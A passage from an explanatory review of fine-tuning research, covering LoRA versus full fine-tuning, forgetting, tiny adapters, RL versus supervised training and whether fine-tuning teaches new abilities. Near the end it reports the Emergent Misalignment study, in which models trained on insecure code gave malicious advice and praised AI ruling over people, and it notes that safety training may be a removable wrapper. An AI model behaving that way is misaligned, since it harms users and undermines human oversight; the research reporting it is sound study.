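| Mathematics questions | GSM8K | 63.4% | 64.2% |

LoRA did clearly worse than full fine-tuning on the two large text collections. It matched full fine-tuning on the question sets, but needed a high rank to do so for programming. After four passes through the programming questions, LoRA scored 35.8% at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64. On a broad mix of chat and other instructions, even low ranks matched full fine-tuning.

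Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting with three multiple-choice tests of common sense and science. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the average score was 61.7% with LoRA and 54.5% with full fine-tuning. Some of that difference is expected, because a model that learns less also changes less. But on the programming questions, LoRA with rank 256 learned as much as full fine-tuning and still forgot less. In mathematics, the two methods forgot about equally, and full fine-tuning had a slightly better balance of learning and forgetting.

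They suggested that LoRA fell short because the updates from full fine-tuning have a rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical LoRA. This is weak evidence by itself because, as they acknowledged, full fine-tuning may settle on a high-rank solution even when a low-rank one exists, and adding small random noise to a weight matrix gives similar singular values. The low scores at ranks 16 and 64 are better evidence that rank limited LoRA's performance on programming.

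LoRA doesn't prevent forgetting either. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that an ordinary LoRA model lost a substantial part of its earlier performance. Penalizing changes to the LoRA weights that matter most for older data recovered about four percentage points. Stronger penalties preserved more of the earlier performance but reduced or slowed new learning.

### New dominant directions

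Even when LoRA and full fine-tuning reach the same accuracy, they leave different marks on the weights. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, split each weight matrix into its separate directions, ordered by strength, before and after training. After full fine-tuning, the ten strongest directions of a matrix nearly always resembled directions it had before. After LoRA, some of them resembled none. Shuttleworth and colleagues called these intruder dimensions. A direction y in the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if

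maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

where the xᵢ are all the directions of the pretrained matrix and ε is a chosen threshold.

A low rank makes intruders more likely because it concentrates the update. If an update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has length 1, its strength in each direction is 0.016 when spread evenly over all 4,096 directions and 0.35 when spread evenly over eight. The higher strength may be comparable to that of the matrix's own strongest directions. Real updates aren't spread evenly, but the intruders did disappear at high rank. Llama 2 7B trained on mathematics had none at rank 2,048.

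Among RoBERTa models trained on MNLI with different learning rates, those with more intruders forgot more of their pretraining. The number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the loss on pretraining text, but no significant correlation with accuracy on MNLI. To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix of models that had already been trained. In one Llama 2 model trained on mathematics, shrinking these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by 0.1%. Forgetting got worse when they instead shrank a pretrained direction of similar strength.

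LoRA still usually forgot less than full fine-tuning after a single task. Intruders therefore help explain why some LoRA runs forget more than others, but not why full fine-tuning usually forgets more.

The result was reversed when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa Base on six tasks in a row, merging the LoRA update into the weights after each task and starting a new one. Each task added its own intruder dimensions, and performance on earlier tasks fell faster than with full fine-tuning at every LoRA rank, and fastest at the lowest rank. The experiment covered only one small model and one sequence of tasks. Keeping a separate LoRA for each task and never merging them avoids the problem.

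### How much data fits into an adapter?

By 2025, LoRA had matched full fine-tuning in some studies and trailed it in others. *LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines wrote that year, attributes much of the difference to the amount of training data. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on an instruction dataset and a reasoning dataset, trying ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate in each case. They compared loss instead of test scores because loss is less noisy.

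At first, LoRA at high rank and full fine-tuning learned at nearly the same rate. Low-rank runs followed the same curve for a while and then learned more slowly, and the lower the rank, the sooner they slowed. On small and medium datasets, LoRA with enough rank matched full fine-tuning.

The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning, so comparing the two at equal learning rates puts LoRA at a disadvantage. LoRA also had to cover the feed-forward matrices, which contain most of the parameters. When it was applied only to attention, as Hu and colleagues had done, it did worse even with the same number of trained parameters. Large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank didn't help with that.

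Thinking Machines offers a rough way to estimate whether an adapter is large enough. Earlier experiments found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. A language model's loss is typically around 1 bit per token. Memorizing a dataset therefore takes at most about as many bits as it has tokens, and learning its general patterns should take fewer.

This estimate doesn't fit all of Biderman and colleagues' results. Their programming questions contained 73 million tokens, or at most about 73 million bits. Rank 16 on Llama 2 7B trains about 40 million parameters, enough to store about 80 million bits, and rank 64 could store four times as much. Adapters of both ranks still scored well below full fine-tuning. The estimate of 2 bits per parameter applies to very long training, so learning probably slows well before an adapter is full. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it can't yet predict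 accurately where LoRA will fall behind.

LoRA also needs less computation. For an N × N matrix, full fine-tuning takes about 3N² multiplications per token: N² to compute the output, N² to pass the gradient back to earlier layers, and N² to compute the gradient of the matrix itself. LoRA skips the last N² and adds 6Nr for its two thin matrices. With N = 4,096 and r = 8, LoRA needs 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning. But Biderman and colleagues found that standard LoRA software often trained more slowly than full fine-tuning.

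### One bit per answer

Reinforcement learning needed far less capacity. When Thinking Machines trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems with rewards for correct answers, LoRA matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Results were similar for Qwen3 8B on harder problems. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites other examples, including a project that spent about $9 to improve the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with LoRA and reinforcement learning.

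Thinking Machines had expected this because of how little information the reward contains. In supervised fine-tuning, every token of a worked solution is something to learn. In the kind of RL it used, the model writes its own solution and receives only a verdict at the end, right or wrong, which is at most one bit. The experiment had about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each:

10,000 × 32 × 1 bit = 320,000 bits

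A rank-1 LoRA for this model has about 3 million parameters, nearly ten times that number. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store about 6 million bits.

The true amount of information is smaller still, because a verdict carries a full bit only if success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds on 1% of its attempts, a verdict carries 0.08 bits on average, and if it never succeeds, the reward contains no information. The argument applies only to methods that learn from a single score per answer, since other kinds of RL can learn from everything the model observes along the way.

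Enough capacity doesn't guarantee that training will find a good solution, so the experiment was necessary to support the argument. Thinking Machines also predicted that a low-rank LoRA should be able to replicate a much larger run, the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because that model learned at most 5.3 million bits from 5.3 million answers.

### Thirteen numbers

If a few hundred thousand bits are enough, then 3 million parameters are more than RL needs. But LoRA can't go lower, because even at rank 1 it trains a whole row and a whole column for each matrix. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, removed this limit with a method they called TinyLoRA:

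W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U and V contain the r strongest directions of the pretrained matrix, and Σ contains their strengths. Each P is a fixed random r × r matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u, and several weight matrices can share them. Morris and colleagues used r = 2. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 196 matrices to adapt, so with 13 trained numbers, about 15 matrices share each one.

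Training a single number can change nearly every weight in a matrix. When TinyLoRA trains only one number, v, the update to W is v times the fixed matrix UΣPVᵀ, which is the same size as W and has almost no zeros. In a matrix with 3,584 rows and columns, changing v therefore shifts practically all of the 12.8 million entries, though bf16 rounding may hide the smallest shifts. Full fine-tuning by RL, by contrast, can adjust billions of numbers separately and still leave most of their stored bf16 values unchanged. Although the TinyLoRA update changes so many weights, its rank is at most 2.

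TinyLoRA changes a matrix only along its strongest directions, so RL can evidently improve a model through those directions, even though *The Path Not Taken* reports that RL tends to avoid them in full fine-tuning.

Morris and colleagues report that training 13 parameters with RL on GSM8K raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. SFT with the same numbers of parameters reached only 83% and 84%. The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The RL run generated about 90,000 answers, so the model needed to retain only a tiny part of the information the rewards could have provided.

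The 15-point gain is probably too high as a measure of what the model learned about arithmetic. The paper's own results table, for models trained on harder problems, starts the same Qwen model at 88.2% on GSM8K:

| Trained numbers | GSM8K | MATH500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 55.2% |

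In this table, training 13 parameters raised the GSM8K score by 3.6 points. The untrained model's scores come from an earlier study, so the prompts or scoring may have differed. The table also gives 76.0% for the untrained 3-billion-parameter model, so a mix-up is possible. If a different prompt can account for 12 points, some of the 15-point gain may come from learning to present answers in the expected way. The gains on harder tests are more convincing. Averaged over all six tests, training 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gave 87%.

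Another concern is that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining, as Morris and colleagues note. Llama 3 models barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers and generally needed about ten times as many as Qwen for the same performance. With 500 numbers, the Llama model reached 85%. The figure of 13 is therefore specific to Qwen, although a few hundred numbers still helped Llama. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer numbers to get within 5% of their best performance, as Aghajanyan and colleagues had found in encoders.

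### Why SFT needs more

Morris and colleagues explain the gap between RL and SFT by what the model has to learn in each. The SFT loss counts every token of a worked solution, so the model has to learn one person's or model's wording and layout as well as the reasoning that leads to the answer. In RL, features of an answer that don't affect its correctness are sometimes rewarded and sometimes not, so their effects tend to cancel out over many attempts.

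Another experiment suggests that the amount of information isn't all that matters. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) first trained a model by RL with ordinary LoRA, then used it as a teacher for a TinyLoRA student. The student wrote its own answers, and the teacher provided feedback on every token. Although this feedback contains far more information than one verdict per answer, the student earned 10% more reward on mathematics than a TinyLoRA model trained directly by RL for the same number of steps. So a tiny adapter can learn from detailed feedback, at least when the text is the model's own. In Morris and colleagues' SFT runs, the text came from elsewhere, and they note that training on the model's own outputs might have given different results.

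Besides mathematics, Zhu and colleagues also tested programming, general-knowledge reasoning and writing database queries. Across the four areas, their small adapters kept 84 to 97% of the teacher's performance. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) applies TinyLoRA to a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters. It trains from a handful to a few hundred numbers to change how high the robot holds an object while carrying it.

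### Short updates and new problems

A short update also has a theoretical advantage, because it has little room to memorize its training examples. Zhu and colleagues proved a bound that makes this precise. If an update takes C bits to write down and the training set has m problems, then with probability at least 1 − δ, accuracy on new problems of the same kind is at least the training accuracy minus

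(1 + 1/√n) · √[(C log 2 + 2 log C + log(2/δ)) / 2m]

where n is the number of answers sampled per problem when measuring the training accuracy. For 13 numbers in bf16, C is 208. With GSM8K's 7,500 training problems, δ = 0.05 and a large n, the penalty is about 0.10. A model that gets 91% right in training would therefore get at least about 81% right on new problems. A rank-1 LoRA with 3 million bf16 numbers has a C of 48 million, if nothing compresses it further, and a penalty of about 47. Since accuracy can't fall by more than 1, this guarantees nothing, though it doesn't mean that such a model generalizes badly.

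Zhu and colleagues' lower bounds on accuracy were 6 to 11% below the measured accuracy of their fine-tuned models, and 9 to 51% above the accuracy of the models they started from. The bounds count only the bits in the update, not those in the pretrained model, so they assume that the pretraining data didn't include the fine-tuning problems, which may not hold for Qwen and GSM8K.

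## Does fine-tuning teach new abilities or bring out existing ones?

Fine-tuning might only bring out abilities that a model gained in pretraining, or it might also teach abilities that the base model (the model before fine-tuning) lacks. Morris and colleagues improved a model's mathematics by training only 13 numbers, which may suggest that the model could already do the mathematics.

The disagreement is hard to settle while "ability" stays vague, but three tests make it more definite. Fine-tuning has brought out an ability if the base model

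- gives the right answers under a different prompt,
- gives them within a reasonable number of attempts, or
- already contains the mechanism that produces them in the fine-tuned model.

If the base model fails all three tests, fine-tuning has taught the ability. The second test needs the word "reasonable" because a model that gives every token some probability will eventually write any answer. A model choosing at random among 40,000 tokens would write a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁶ attempts, which wouldn't count as having the ability. A model can pass the third test and fail the others, since a middle layer may compute an answer that never reaches the output.

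### Wrappers around old abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied the mechanisms in small transformers whose abilities they knew in advance. They built some with Tracr, a tool that converts a short program into transformer weights, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. They defined a model as having an ability f if, for every input x of the relevant kind, a linear readout from some layer gives f(x). By this definition, a model still has an ability if later layers hide it.

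In one experiment, Jain and colleagues took a model that could count one letter, say *a*, and fine-tuned it to count another, say *b*. In the fine-tuning strings, the *b*'s always outnumbered the *a*'s by the same amount. If that amount was two, the model could get every training example right by counting the *a*'s and adding two. When such a shortcut existed, the model often learned it. It kept its old function f and applied a small correction g to the output, giving g(f(x)). Jain and colleagues called g a wrapper. With this shortcut, the model answers five for a string with three of each letter, when the correct answer is three.

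Removing a few weights or neurons often removed the wrapper, and the model went back to its old task. Linear probes could still recover the old answers after fine-tuning. When an old ability seemed lost, a few steps of training on some of the original data restored it. Jain and colleagues saw abilities return just as quickly in a language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They warn that safety training may also be a wrapper that later fine-tuning on an unrelated task could accidentally remove.

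This is good evidence that a model can keep an ability it no longer shows, but weaker evidence about where new abilities come from. The fine-tuning tasks were close to ones the models could already do, so the models already had abilities that fine-tuning could put a wrapper around.

### The same circuit, with additions

Researchers don't know a large model's mechanisms in advance and have to find them. A circuit is a small part of a network that can do a task when the rest is switched off. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) found a circuit for tracking objects. The model reads a text that lists the contents of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, ...", and has to complete "Box F contains the".

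To find the circuit in Llama-7B, researchers ran the model on the real text and on a scrambled version. They then replaced the signal along one path at a time with the one from the scrambled run. If the probability of "apple" dropped sharply, the path mattered. This method identified 72 attention heads in four groups. The earlier groups pass along the position of the correct object in the text, and the last group attends to that position and retrieves the object.

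Prakash and colleagues then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, with the other heads switched off:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets with the same number of heads got almost nothing right. Prakash and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning improves an existing mechanism instead of replacing it. Copying activations from a fine-tuned model's circuit into Llama-7B also improved Llama-7B's answers, so the two models must represent the task in similar ways.

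The original circuit reproduces 88% or 89% of the arithmetic models' accuracy, but Llama already had most of that accuracy before arithmetic training. The training added 16 points, and the original circuit accounts for only 6 or 7 of them. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72. So fine-tuning strengthened the original circuit and also brought in many more heads.

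Llama was fairly good at this task from the start, which makes reuse more likely. For *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose tasks that base models do badly, such as adding three-digit numbers, continuing number sequences and finding least common multiples. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B and two larger models, and tracked the circuit during training. A circuit here consists of nodes, such as attention heads, and edges, the connections through which one node affects another. They scored each edge by how much it influenced the output and kept the top 5%.

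On three of the tasks, the circuit's edges changed two to three times as much as its nodes, relative to the initial number of each. Most of the new nodes were in the middle and later layers, and the early layers hardly changed. This suggests that the models learned arithmetic mainly by connecting existing parts in new ways.

Part of this difference comes from how nodes and edges are counted, though. A node drops out of a circuit only when it loses all its important edges, so nodes will look more stable than edges in almost any network that changes. The untrained models' circuits reproduced their models' outputs well, but most of those outputs were wrong, so these weren't circuits for doing arithmetic correctly. By the third test, the parts of the mechanism existed before fine-tuning, but the complete mechanism didn't.

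The internal effects of fine-tuning also depend on the training method. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods of training on preferences in three small models, using linear probes to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones in the models' activations. The two kinds of answer were easier to tell apart after training with GRPO or KTO, but harder after DPO in two of the models. Yet the Llama model's average score on a set of chat questions was similar before training (6.33), after KTO (6.31) and after DPO (6.45). A result about the internal effects of one method may therefore not hold for another, even if the models behave alike. All three models had already had instruction tuning, so the study doesn't show what the first round of fine-tuning does.

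### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known claim that fine-tuning brings out existing abilities is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. According to this hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment (training it to be a good assistant) teaches it which style and format to use.

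If fine-tuning brings out existing abilities, a few examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen requests and responses, about 750,000 tokens. On 300 new requests, people judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. Zhou's model also did better than a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

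The 43% includes ties, so people preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57%. More seriously, a preference between two chat answers depends heavily on style, which biases the comparison towards a hypothesis about style.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing Llama-2-chat with its base model. They had the chat model answer 1,000 requests. At each token of an answer, they gave the base model the same request and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. The base model ranked it first in 77.7% of positions and among the top three in 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly words such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot", which shape an answer or begin a refusal. For facts, such as the name of a dog breed, the base model would mostly have chosen the same tokens. The two models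 differed most near the start of an answer.

These percentages make the models look more alike than they are, because the base model always continues from text that the chat model wrote, which already sets the tone and the plan. The base model would have chosen a different token about once every four or five positions, and each different choice can change the text that follows. A single token such as "sorry" can also determine whether the model helps at all.

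The prompting experiment in the same study is stronger evidence. Lin and colleagues left the base models unchanged and gave them a prompt containing some general instructions and three fixed examples in the style of a good assistant's answers. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B matched or beat the fine-tuned versions on a varied set of requests. The base models therefore pass the first test for ordinary assistant behaviour.

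### Reasoning improves with more examples

Mathematics is a harder case for the hypothesis. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, multi-step questions or instruction following. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as a power law,

P ∝ D^(1/b)

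where b depends on the model and the task. They also had GPT-4o classify the mistakes. After 100 examples, Llama 3 8B had largely stopped making formatting mistakes, but its reasoning mistakes continued to fall as the number of examples grew.

They then compared two Llama 3 8B models, each fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. The one trained on Zhou and colleagues' chat examples solved 14.7% of GSM8K problems, and the one trained on GSM8K's own solutions solved 46.5%. GPT-4o rated the chat-trained model's answers better overall in 84.4% of cases and the other model's in 0.24%. Zhou and colleagues' measure of success could therefore miss a large difference in mathematical ability.

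This refutes the claim that a few examples are always enough. It doesn't prove that the extra examples taught the model to reason, because bringing out an existing ability reliably might also take thousands of examples. Another result from Raghavendra and colleagues favours the view that fine-tuning brings out existing abilities. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after March 2023, the base model's knowledge cutoff. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly before fine-tuning and 32% after fine-tuning on multi-step questions that contained nothing about these events. The additional correct answers must have come from pretraining or from better guessing.

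### Measuring what fine-tuning adds

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the question of how many examples a model needs with how much information it needs. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T, given θ

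The program may contain a prompt, training examples or an adapter such as LoRA, and the model itself can compress the text. The hypothesis is then that a short program is enough for many difficult tasks once the pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but the length of any working program is an upper limit on it.

A 4,358-bit (545-byte) program raised Olmo 3 32B's score on GSM8K to 72.2%. Without a program, the pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. With a program, the 7-billion-parameter version scored at most 1.1% when it started from random weights, compared with 67.6% from the pretrained weights. So the programs relied almost entirely on what the models had learned in pretraining.

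But the last few points of accuracy required much larger programs. The pretrained version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, reached its best GSM8K score, 58.4%, only with a program of about 6 gigabytes. After its developers post-trained it, a program of about 10,000 bits was enough for a higher score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this to mean that post-training makes the results of pretraining easier to reach. However, SmolLM3's best score also rose to 82.8%, so post-training seems to have added something that their programs couldn't extract from the pretrained model. Some of this may come from GSM8K's training problems, which were in the post-training data.

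The measure is useful for comparing methods, but a short program could teach a new ability rather than bring out an old one. The rules of long division fit into 545 bytes, so a model that had never seen them could learn them from a program of that length.

### Many attempts against one

The idea that fine-tuning brings out existing abilities looks most plausible for reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, because the model can learn only from solutions it happens to produce. Researchers have also argued about the idea most in this setting.

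Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied the second test, using a measure called pass@k. This is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers compared base or instruction-tuned models with versions trained by RL on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its RL version when each had 128 attempts.

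Two invented problems show how this can happen:

| | Success rate on problem 1 | Success rate on problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

RL has made the model much better at a single attempt, but has removed its small chance on the second problem.

With hundreds of attempts, a model might get the right number by luck. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. Luck is also unlikely in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests. In a smaller check on two competition problems, the base model assigned high probability to the solutions its RL version wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL made existing solutions more likely and didn't produce new kinds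 of reasoning.

Supervised fine-tuning on a much stronger model's reasoning had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. By the second test, this training taught the model something new. Because the training text came from another model, it could contain methods that the base model would almost never have tried.

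### The replies

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer RL training would change the result. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. They reported that it solved some problems that the base model failed on every attempt.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that pass@256 is bound to fall under ordinary RL, even if the model is learning. RL typically samples about eight solutions per problem. If one of the eight is right, the success rate is probably near 1/8, so the chance that all 256 attempts fail is about 10⁻¹⁵. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it still makes the model's answers less varied, which can make it fail on other problems.

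Chen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, average accuracy on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it no longer solved a larger number that the base model could. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests.

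So a fall in the average doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new, but the evidence that it has learned something is less convincing. A problem that the base model solves once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256, and so looking beyond the model's ability. The training on failed problems also never showed the model a correct solution to them. It could only make wrong answers less likely, which is an unlikely way to teach a new method. With Chen and colleagues' final method, pass@256 on a 2025 mathematics competition rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. On the other three tests, it stayed within half a percentage point of the base model's.

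Other papers also question what the crossover means. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) attributes it to training that moves probability from some problems to others, and rejects the idea that the base model sets an absolute ceiling. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at the edge of what a model can solve, provides a teacher's help on them, and then applies RL. The method improved both pass@1 and pass@256 in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' result for DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, because the teacher again supplies what the model rarely produces.

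Two studies of models' internal workings reached different conclusions. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features whose scores for involvement in reasoning rose from about zero during reinforcement learning (RL), and treats them as newly built. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) finds that RL changed the final output probabilities without reshaping how the model represents arithmetic errors. Both could be right, since they measured different things. Also, a score near zero before RL could mean either that a feature was missing or that it existed but wasn't involved in reasoning.

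### Choosing and combining strategies

Researchers can more easily tell whether a strategy is new if they control which strategies the model has seen. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) did this with an unfamiliar arithmetic, in which arbitrary symbols stood for the numbers 0 to 10 and results wrapped round after 10. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of steps and asked for the result. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number. A solution could work forwards through the steps, which is easier for the first kind of problem, or backwards from the end, which is easier for the second.

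They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on solutions to problems with two to five steps, then used RL on problems with six to nine. Approximate accuracies on new problems of each length were:

| Strategies in the supervised examples | Short problems, before RL | Long problems, after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 80% | 60% |
| Backwards only | 80% | 50% |
| Both, chosen at random | 80% | at least 95% |

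The third model learned during RL to match the strategy to the problem. The other two never discovered the strategy they hadn't seen. RL also made the models more reliable at carrying out a strategy they already had, but only if the RL problems were harder than the supervised ones.

When 90% of the RL problems were of the first kind, about 90% of the solutions ended up working forwards. RL can therefore make an existing habit common. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that this explains why backtracking became frequent in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning during RL training.

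The experiment put RL at a disadvantage in one respect, because each model had already trained on its supervised examples 20 times. This probably made the model very unlikely to produce the missing strategy, so RL had little chance to find and reward that strategy.

Making a model more reliable at each step can greatly increase how often it solves a whole problem. Suppose a solution takes five steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It then solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts. If RL on easier problems raises each step to 90%, it succeeds 59% of the time. By the second test, RL has taught the model to solve the problem, since the base model would almost certainly fail in 256 attempts. By the third, RL has brought out an existing ability, since the base model could already do each step some of the time. Some of the dispute over RL comes from applying different tests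 to cases like this.

Models can't always combine what they have learned. According to *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by RL on separate mathematical skills often solved more than 69% of problems that needed one skill, but mostly failed when a problem needed two. On problems that called for a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. All of these studies applied ordinary RL to fairly small models in short runs, so they don't establish a limit on what larger runs can do.

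### How far does a fine-tuned change spread?

Fine-tuning on one kind of text can change a model's behaviour on another. If the fine-tuning text lacks something the model needs for that behaviour, the model must have learned it in pretraining. For example, fine-tuning on arithmetic exercises, which don't mention apples or boxes, improved Llama-7B's accuracy at tracking objects from 66% to 82%. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 examples, only 13 of which paired a harmful request with a full or partial refusal, and it responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive requests.

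In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then sometimes gave malicious advice or praised the idea of AI ruling over people in conversations unrelated to code. Since the code samples contain no such opinions, a plausible explanation is that training strengthened something more general from pretraining, such as a representation of a malicious speaker. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training data gave a harmless reason for wanting insecure code, such as a class on computer security, so it depended on what the code implied about its writer.

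Developers want good behaviour to spread in the same way, but the results are mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but it did not improve results on separate audits. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

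Narrow effects are common in the other experiments too. Raghavendra and colleagues' chat examples did little for mathematics, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues' models with one strategy improved only on the kind of problem it suited. One possible reason is that fine-tuning adds only a wrapper. If a shortcut fits all the training examples, as with the model that counted *a*'s and added two, learning the more general rule would not lower the loss. More varied examples would rule out more shortcuts.

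### Why a small weight change doesn't answer the question

A small update can bring out an existing ability or create a new one. Suppose a network computes both a + b and a × b, and one weight selects which to output. Changing that weight from 0 to 1 switches the output from the product to the sum. The network could already add, and a probe would have found the sum before the change.

A second network might have one layer that computes a × b and a later layer that can multiply its input by c, but with a weight of 0 connecting them. Changing that weight to 1 makes the network compute a × b × c, which no part of it computed before. This update has the same size, sparsity and rank as the first network's, so we can only tell the two apart by knowing what each network could do beforehand.

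Large updates are no easier to interpret than small ones. Full fine-tuning changes nearly every weight, even if the examples teach only a style of answering. Altaf's random update ruined a model's arithmetic, although it was no larger than the real update that improved the model's arithmetic.

The number 13 is therefore weak evidence that Morris and colleagues' Qwen model could already do the mathematics. Yue and colleagues' samples are better evidence, because base models of the same family solved most such problems given enough attempts.
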